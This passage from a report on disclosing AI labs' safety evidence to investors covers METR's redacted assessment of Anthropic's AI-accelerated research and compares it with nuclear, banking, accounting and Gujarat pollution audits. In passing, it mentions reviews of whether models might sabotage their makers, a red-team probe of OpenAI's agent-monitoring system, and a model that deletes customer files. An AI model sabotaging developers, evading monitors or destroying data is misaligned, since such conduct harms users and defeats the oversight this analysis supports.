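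METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of it, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

### What METR could not publish

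Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic could remove the evidence for a finding but could not stop METR from publishing the finding itself.

METR used this right at the start of its assessment, stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

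Some of the weakest evidence did appear, including informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is also a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve, since a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for computing power.

The table uses METR's tests to compare the redactions in the three assessments. METR did not present its November results this way, so the November column is an interpretation of what it published.

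| Test | October 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small redactions, mostly on training methods and differences between models | Five passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | METR agreed | METR agreed, but would have changed some labels | METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it |
| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage | Readers must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal |
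| Materiality | A few estimates and details mattered | Little influence on the conclusions | The conclusions depended heavily on the missing evidence |

In the earlier reviews, METR assessed whether particular models might sabotage their makers, which it could do without much detail on how Anthropic trains them. The November review covered the pace of Anthropic's research, so most of the evidence was itself a trade secret. The difference does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive in general. An auditor who checks whether a lab finished its safety tests on time would seldom need evidence that reveals trade secrets.

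Anthropic also narrowed the investigation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has published its own snapshot of this division, so investors can see the company's figures but not an outsider's confirmation of them. They know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. A contract for an investor attestation would also need to let the auditor disclose dropped checks, because a right to report redactions does not cover questions the lab removes from the investigation.

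METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A paid auditor would similarly worry about losing a client.

### Had research doubled in speed?

The difference between slightly less than two and slightly more matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, explains that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause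 is plausibly AI rather than something like faster growth in computing power.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim for investors.

METR read a private version of the report, which expressed more doubt than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

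Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. The estimate and the threshold differed by 0.03, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these figures. Competitive concerns do not explain the omission well, because a rival would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly two" than from "not yet two".

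METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this doubt nearly three months after the public report. An investor who bought into Anthropic privately during that time would have had only the report's firmer statement, unless the company had told them more.

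### What a buyer of the shares could learn

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, three days before METR finished its work. The assessment came out on November 5, and trading began on November 19. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The timing suggests that Anthropic added the sentence in an amendment.

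Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. If so, the filing would have described an event that had already happened as a future risk, as Alphabet did when it warned of privacy failures. But Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the average over a 19-month period when progress may have been unusually slow. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, not overall progress, and it considered a rate as low as 1.3 plausible. In addition, "imminently" is a strong word for a prospectus, and buyers had two weeks to read METR's assessment before trading began.

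| A buyer's question | What METR published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with wide uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Much of the reasoning, and figures for each stage of training |
| Will the acceleration continue? | METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
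| How much compute goes to safety? | No finding | Anthropic dropped the check |

The third answer, from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), may be the most valuable to a buyer. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Faster research is therefore good news for Anthropic's revenue as well as a warning about whether people can keep control of the process. The missing forecasts would help a buyer value the shares but would also help a competitor plan.

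Cotra used a single published figure, METR's estimate, to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power is growing at its old rate and better algorithms alone have doubled the overall rate of progress, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She assumes two to three times as fast.

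Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(L × C). If C follows its earlier trend, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last. She calls the result very uncertain, and checking it would require the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed.

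Most investors would have seen much less than this. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the assessment on the day it appeared, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP did not mention the range from 1.3 to 3 or the limit to well-specified tasks.

The assessment also left most of an investor's safety questions unanswered, because METR had not set out to answer them. METR did not count unresolved incidents, review the security of the model weights or check whether Anthropic had completed its tests before each release. It did not address its report to buyers of the shares either, so they would find it very hard to sue METR if the estimate proved wrong.

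### Should readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement?

Cotra had objected to this kind of report six weeks before it appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

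She gave three reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the labs, who gain less from fast development, need evidence before they can help set standards. And outsiders cannot tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one if they see only a verdict.

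Cotra also doubted that verification was the right task yet. She thinks the labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. This is a serious objection to having auditors attest that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to having them attest to a narrow fact, such as whether a lab finished its tests before a release, because two auditors with the same records should be able to agree.

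She accepts that an evaluator must sometimes redact trade secrets, and that METR did not publish everything about its methods when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But the November assessment fell short of her standard, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic has not answered Cotra directly, but it has answered the general complaint. In its October statement on independent evaluators, it argued that it could not publish everything, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". After the assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended the redactions on the same competitive grounds that Anthropic later gave the British parliamentary committee.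 White told the committee that the company "broadly" agreed with the conclusions and was still weighing secrecy against outside checking.

This disagreement stems partly from differences in the evidence. Cotra wants rivals to copy methods for keeping a model under control, and most of the public should too. But if rivals copied how a lab doubled its pace, the danger could grow. Anthropic's reason is therefore stronger for the November redactions than for most safety information, though it does not apply equally to every item. A month later Anthropic published figures on its pretraining loss, and METR had seen pretraining measurements during its visit, so some of what Anthropic considered too sensitive in November may have been publishable by December.

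Cotra's third reason matters most to investors. Few funds could interpret raw training data, and many would happily rely on a competent evaluator's judgement. But they need some way to tell whether the evaluator is competent, such as letting a second trusted reader see the full version. Byrne asked Anthropic for a confidential copy by December 11 and complained that its reasoning added to concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Neither step would give investors the evidence, but a lawmaker who read it could tell them whether METR's conclusions were fair.

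### Evaluators with desks at the lab

Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators lasting access, partly to meet its pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access comparable to an Anthropic employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

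Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The problem with the November assessment could therefore recur, although evaluators who stay for months should find it easier to notice what a lab leaves out of its reports. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody could repeat the most important parts of the November assessment without the missing evidence.

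Independence is harder to arrange for a large contractor than for a small nonprofit. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares. But according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company whose models it tests. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

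### Can evaluators keep the secrets?

Attackers have already targeted METR. METR (2026) reported in August that someone had stolen an access key in March and used it to run up a large bill on publicly available models. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. After investigating with outside security consultants, METR believes that no one obtained sensitive information in either incident. It described both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

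Both incidents came after August 1, 2025, the date of the accountants' Type 1 opinion on METR's testing platform. They don't contradict that opinion, but they show why a lab should check the date and scope of such a report before sharing secrets.

An evaluator that knows several companies' secrets could do more damage in one breach than a careless investor could. METR's partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. Evaluators can also take what they know to a new employer. The team member who turned down Anthropic's offer could have accepted it, and a METR researcher who had studied OpenAI's systems could take a job at Anthropic. OpenAI would then find it as hard to prove a breach of confidence as it would against a fund that owns shares in both labs.

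Evaluators can also reveal secrets in what they publish, and delaying publication reduces that risk for some findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, their published account describes the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI says it has since repaired the weaknesses that affected its live systems. METR has not verified the repairs.

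## What do confidential audits in other industries show?

Outsiders have examined AI labs' confidential evidence in depth only since about 2025, so nobody knows how often such reviews miss something serious. Nuclear plants, banks and listed companies have undergone confidential reviews for decades. These reviews seem to work best when the company can't choose its reviewer and someone with power over the company acts on the result. But even a good review can leave investors knowing very little.

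### Nuclear plants: a rating the insurer sees

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. President Carter's panel on the accident had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

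About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other power companies, spend two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then rates the site from 1, the best, to 5. When the commission wrote, about 40% of sites were rated 1 and 10 to 15% were rated 3 or 4. A 5 means problems serious enough to shut the site down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO does not publish the ratings. Once a year its president reveals them at a private meeting of the chief executives of all the power companies, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. INPO also tells the federal nuclear regulator about serious problems at a plant.

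INPO shares the ratings with one other organisation, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plants' owners. NEIL covers damage to the plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. Its staff may read the ratings at INPO's office but don't get copies. Plants with better ratings pay lower premiums, though the commission did not say how much lower.

Plant owners accept these inspections partly because they have little choice. NEIL requires them to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight, and no owner has ever tried to prove it. NEIL insures essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019).

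Owners also have a financial interest in one another's safety, because a disaster at one plant could cost every other owner money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's (NEIL's) *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) charged a Texas plant about $1.3 million for a year and allowed the insurer to demand up to $6.6 million more. AM Best, a rating agency, reported in 2020 that NEIL could demand ten times a member's yearly premium, though it never had.

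Plant owners' shared reputation matters too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how they realised after Three Mile Island that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident. The regulator's power also backs INPO. From late 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The regulator eventually ordered a shutdown, and INPO criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

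Nuclear safety has improved a great deal since the 1980s, but federal regulation also changed, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. INPO has also missed problems, including a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002. NEI Nuclear Notes' *Safety Culture on Frontline* (2010), an industry blog post, calls it a near miss. Insurance alone isn't enough either. Trout notes that plant owners already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island.

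A power company's shareholders don't see its rating and know only that an insurer has seen it and still offers cover. A shared reputation can even encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

AI labs would find it hard to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear power companies could lend inspectors to one another because their plants used similar designs and had few secrets to protect. The US offshore drilling regulator warned the oil spill commission that oil companies might resist inspections that exposed proprietary technology. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but much of an AI lab's safety work is proprietary. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers inspect its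 unreleased models, so an institute for AI labs would need full-time inspectors who aren't on loan from rival labs.

### Banks: a rating the law hides from investors

US bank examiners also rate banks from 1 to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1999). Only regulators and the bank's senior managers know the rating, and federal rules forbid the bank to reveal it. PCBB's *No Winking Please* (2009), a newsletter for bankers, points out that a bank with a worse rating pays more for deposit insurance, so here too an insurer charges for a risk that shareholders can't see.

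One reason for the secrecy is the fear of bank runs. Depositors who learn that a bank is rated 4 may withdraw their money and cause the failure of a bank that could have recovered. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* gives an example from 1932, when Congress published the names of banks that had borrowed from a government rescue fund. Banks became reluctant to borrow, and a larger wave of runs followed.

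Another reason to keep routine bank examinations private is that examiners depend on banks' cooperation. The Richmond Fed (2009) summarises the economist Edward Simpson Prescott's argument that publishing the results would make it more expensive for examiners to collect the information. Letting banks volunteer their ratings would have much the same effect, because a bank that didn't disclose its rating would appear to have a bad one.

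The case for secrecy is weaker in a crisis, when investors may fear that every bank is in trouble. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?*, the Federal Reserve published bank-by-bank stress test results in 2009 but released less detail two years later.

The first reason hardly applies to AI labs. A lab has no depositors, and investors in a private lab can't simply withdraw their money. The second does apply, because an auditor needs engineers to speak frankly.

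Bank investors may not know about many of the problems that examiners find. In June 2023, 18 large US banks had 221 unresolved findings from their examiners, up from 157 a year earlier, and about half of the banks had an unsatisfactory rating, according to Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024). Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank. But the bank's published accounts already showed about $15 billion in paper losses on bonds, and few investors had reacted.

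From March 2000, a change in the law let banking groups enter new businesses only if their banks had ratings of 1 or 2, both overall and for management. A group that entered a new business therefore revealed that its banks' confidential ratings met this standard. The Chicago Fed's *Do Markets React to Regulatory Information?* (2001) describes a study of 366 such groups, in which share prices already seemed to reflect the examiners' view of management and bond prices did not react significantly.

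This suggests that investors lose little from the secrecy, but the test was weak because it mostly revealed good ratings, and only three groups looked eligible but didn't take part. The economists Allen Berger and Sally Davies found in 1998 that markets anticipated improvements in ratings but reacted to downgrades only afterwards. So secrecy may mainly hide bad news from investors. Investors can also partly guess a bank's rating from the detailed accounts it publishes every quarter. Labs publish much less about safety, so their investors would probably learn more from seeing a confidential rating.

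### Company accounts: the missing money at Wirecard

A listed company's auditor examines confidential records and publishes an opinion, so investors see the result. This can fail badly, as it did at Wirecard, a German payments company. The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. The company filed for insolvency a week later.

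Wirecard claimed that trustees held the money in Asian bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. An auditor would normally ask the bank directly. The Financial Times reported that EY did not do this with the Singapore bank from 2016 to 2018, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY said the fraud was elaborate and of a kind that even a thorough audit might not uncover.

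Investors had some warning about Wirecard, because the Financial Times published allegations of false accounting early in 2019. But EY approved the company's 2018 accounts that April. The German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

A second examination, by another accounting firm, did much to expose the problem. Wirecard hired KPMG in October 2019, and six months later KPMG reported that it could not confirm the existence of much of the business Wirecard claimed to do through outside partners. In 2023, much too late to help Wirecard's shareholders, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients such as listed companies.

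Cash is about the easiest thing an auditor can measure, and accountants' rules for checking it are generations old. Those rules did not help because EY relied on evidence that came through the company and its associates. An auditor of an AI lab would make a similar mistake by relying only on the lab's summary of its test results. The auditor could instead ask the lab's cloud supplier how much computing power the lab had used and compare the answer with the lab's list of training runs.

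### What happened when polluters could no longer choose their auditors

Compared with a single scandal, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence of how auditors usually behave and what would improve them. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

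The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

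The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings taken under the old system, to see how honest its auditors were. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

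The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than their skill or character.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories in the new system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

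The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed the behaviour of the factories most likely to face these threats.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so their results show the combined effect. They have only limited evidence on the effect of each change.

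| Part of the new system | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, because it began together with central payment and repeat checks |
| Central payment at a higher fee | None. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because the same firms still reported less honestly under the old system |
| Repeat checks | Tentative. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent check |
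| Bonus for accuracy | Moderate. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began, but all auditors in the new system became eligible at once |

The parts also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. An auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients if assignment were not random.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had continued. The reports also went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, a power that investors who receive an auditor's summary don't have.

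### Do audits of AI labs meet the same conditions?

The table compares these systems with reviews of AI labs.

| System | Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | Does anyone check the findings? | What can follow a bad result? | What do investors see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | INPO inspects every plant; owners pay according to how many reactors they have | The regulator and insurers also inspect | Pressure from other owners, higher premiums or a shutdown | Nothing directly |
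| Banks | Government agencies send examiners | The deposit insurer can examine the bank itself | Higher premiums, orders and limits on business | Some stress-test results, but no ratings |
| Wirecard | The company paid an auditor that its shareholders formally elected | Not until KPMG's review | Collapse, once the auditor refused to sign | A published opinion |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers assigned auditors; a central pool paid them | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | Fines, closure or loss of power | Nothing directly |
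| AI labs, late 2026 | The lab chooses whom to admit; some evaluators accept no fee | Nobody does so routinely | Mostly bad publicity | A public report or summary, often with redactions |

AI labs only partly meet the condition that auditors be paid independently. METR took no fee for its November assessment of Anthropic, but it still needed the company's permission for access. From 2028 Illinois will forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but labs will still choose their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The leading labs could pay into a common fund according to their size, as the power companies do.

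Penalties are even weaker. No US regulator can close a lab over a poor audit, the fines in Illinois are small, and a popular lab can replace investors who object.

AI labs also have no insurer that does what NEIL does for nuclear plants. According to Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the new AI policies cover small and medium accidents but not catastrophes. Trout argues that governments should require labs to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual owned by the labs, because the labs are unlikely to create one themselves. Such an insurer could demand confidential audits and charge careless labs more. But Trout acknowledges that insurers sometimes help clients avoid lawsuits or bury damaging information instead of preventing harm.

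Several AI evaluators may test the same model, but no independent body routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that has overseen US company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. California's planned register of AI auditors could help exclude unqualified firms, but registration alone can't show whether an auditor's findings are right.

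There is no settled standard either, and Brundage and colleagues say that labs can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of a review.

### AI risk has no unit of measurement

A sceptic could object that these comparisons make AI audits seem easier to verify than they are. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, and an accountant can ask a bank how much money is in an account. But two evaluators who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may disagree in good faith, perhaps because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. A repeat check would then show that they disagreed but not who was right, so nobody could fairly pay a bonus for accuracy.

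This is a strong objection to an audit that claims to measure a lab's overall risk. INPO and bank examiners do rate things that have no unit, such as the quality of management, but they have compared many similar plants and banks over decades and have seen some fail. There are only a few leading AI labs, and none has had a catastrophe that could be used to test a rating. Even bank ratings remain in dispute. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, complains in *Shifting Sands in Supervision* that the subjective management rating distorts the overall result.

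The objection matters less for narrow facts in a lab's records, such as the dates of its tests. An independent body could assign auditors to check these facts, and repeat a sample of the auditors' work, without waiting for a science of AI risk. But labs might concentrate on whatever the auditors count. INPO avoids checklists for this reason.

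## What other ways are there to inform investors without giving them the details?

A proper audit of an AI lab needs trained auditors and agreed criteria, and both are scarce. Investors can get some of the same information in other ways. A group of large funds would probably learn most from an expert it appoints itself, while small investors would gain more from incident figures that every lab reports in the same way. Cryptographic proofs now work on large models, at least in prototypes, but they can verify only how a model answered a test.

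### An expert appointed by the investors

Twelve funds considering the same funding round could jointly hire one specialist instead of each asking the lab for its incident log. The specialist would sign an NDA with the lab, read the log and the repair records, question the engineers and tell the funds only the conclusions. For example, the specialist might report that the lab has fixed the causes of all but one of its serious incidents.

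This expert works for the investors, who choose the questions and pay the bill, whereas an auditor who attests to a lab's claim usually works for the lab. The investors also have a contract with the expert, so they can sue over careless work more easily than outsiders can sue a lab's auditor. If the job cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, each of the twelve funds would pay $25,000 to $50,000. If each holder of the details had a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak would fall from about 6% for twelve funds with their own copies to about 2.5% for an expert team of five.

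Clean teams do similar work when competitors plan to merge. Their members are outside lawyers, consultants and sometimes employees with no part in sales or pricing. The buyer wants to know the seller's prices and customers, but the two will still be rivals if the merger falls through, and exchanging such details can break competition law. The team therefore gives the managers only totals and averages. The pharmacy company Omnicare sued two health insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, partly over what they had told each other before merging. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2011, partly because the insurers had exchanged mostly general or averaged information and lawyers had screened the sensitive parts.

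A clean team would suit a strategic investor that is also a rival, such as Google. With an ordinary fund, the lab would worry more about where the expert works next, and could bar the expert from advising rival labs for a year or two. The federal court in northern California has a model order for patent cases that similarly bars people who read an opponent's secret technical material from helping to draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

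Such a restriction would put off some good candidates. The funds might also choose a lenient expert, because a fund that badly wants the shares may not want bad news. Or each fund might wait for the others to pay. The answers can reveal secrets if investors can ask as many questions as they like. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million, so a lab would be wise to agree on the questions beforehand.

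### A reading room

A lab can also let investors' representatives read documents in a supervised room where phones and copying are not allowed. The nuclear insurer NEIL reads plants' safety ratings in a similar way. In US patent cases, software companies often show their source code on a computer with no internet connection, and the other side may print only short extracts.

A lab can let investors read documents without keeping copies. This prevents bulk copying, and a hacker who breaks into a fund's files won't find the documents there. But investors can still remember what they read. They would struggle to memorise a classifier's settings, but could easily remember the number of serious incidents or the basic idea of a new test.

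A reading room also can't protect documents that exist elsewhere. From February 2016, members of the German parliament could read the draft of a trade agreement between the EU and the US in a guarded room at the economy ministry, for up to two hours at a time. In May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the draft after retyping them to remove marks that could have identified the copy. The leak may well have come from someone who had their own copy, in which case the guarded room couldn't have prevented it.

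Two hours would also give a reader only 30 seconds for each incident in a log of 240, and a partner at a venture fund may not know which ones matter. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. A model running inside the lab could search the log and give the reader a count of the cases in which someone got around a safeguard. The reader would need to check some answers against the original entries, especially if the lab had built the model.

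Nor does a reading room usually preserve attorney-client privilege if the lab shows an investor its lawyer's advice.

### Different access for different investors

A lab could tell everyone about an incident but vary the detail. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files.

| Reader | What the lab tells them |
|---|---|
| The board's safety committee | The customer's name, the full cause, the code change and any weakness still open |
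| Large investors, under an NDA | The date, the type of failure, the cost and whether a test confirmed the repair |
| All investors | One serious incident this quarter, repaired in nine days |

The most dangerous details stay with directors, who owe the company a duty of loyalty. Some labs already have a suitable board committee. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024 and gave it the power to delay a model's release.

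Small investors are the most at risk. A large fund that has read about an unfixed problem could sell its shares to an SPV whose clients have read only the one-line summary. That could be securities fraud, but the buyers might never find out. The lab also has to keep the versions consistent, because a summary that is much more positive than the large investors' report may be a half-truth. Once the lab goes public, the limits on private briefings make the middle level hard to keep.

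The arrangement could leave directors less well informed. Because stockholders may be able to inspect the papers that directors receive, a lab that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep the log from its safety committee. Investors could ask for a written rule requiring the lab to give the committee the log.

### Standard incident figures

A lab can publish figures to all its investors at once, and they reveal almost nothing that a rival could use in its own systems. The table shows what a hypothetical lab might publish for one year.

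| Severity | Definition | New incidents | First found by an outsider | Closed by year's end | Median days to repair | Oldest still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death, serious injury or theft of model weights | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Serious | Harm to a customer or to another organisation's systems | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 200 days |
| Minor | A safeguard failed, but nobody came to harm | 48 | 3 | 45 | 12 | 64 days |

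The median in the second row looks good because it leaves out the worst case, an incident still open after 200 days. The lab repaired the other four serious incidents in 4, 6, 9 and 11 days, so the median and average are both 7.5 days. Counting the open incident at 200 days would raise the median only to 9 days, but the average to 46. A lab that never repaired its hardest problems could report very fast repairs, so investors need the last column as well.

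A lab could also improve its figures through the definitions it chooses. It could count a harm to a customer only after the customer complains, combine several related events into one incident, or close an incident after finding a workaround, without repairing the cause. It could also monitor its models less, and so find fewer incidents. The column for incidents that outsiders found first would partly reveal reduced monitoring, because a lab that stops looking will hear about more of its failures from others.

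A growing lab will also tend to have more incidents even if it becomes more careful. US employers deal with this problem by reporting an injury rate. They multiply the number of recordable injuries by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divide by the hours their staff worked. A lab could similarly divide its incidents by the hours its AI agents worked. If it had 10 incidents in 50 million hours one year and 15 in 150 million the next, the rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per million hours. Investors need the number of incidents as well as the rate, because the lab has to pay for each incident.

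The US injury rate also has a loophole, because injuries that need only first aid don't count. Even an honestly reported figure can measure the wrong danger. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that led to lost working time. That record was weak evidence of whether the crew could control the well. Investors would likewise learn little from a low count of deleted files about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

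Figures are most useful if an outside body writes the definitions and every lab uses them. When a definition changes, labs should recalculate the figures for earlier years, as companies do with their accounts.

### Details after a delay

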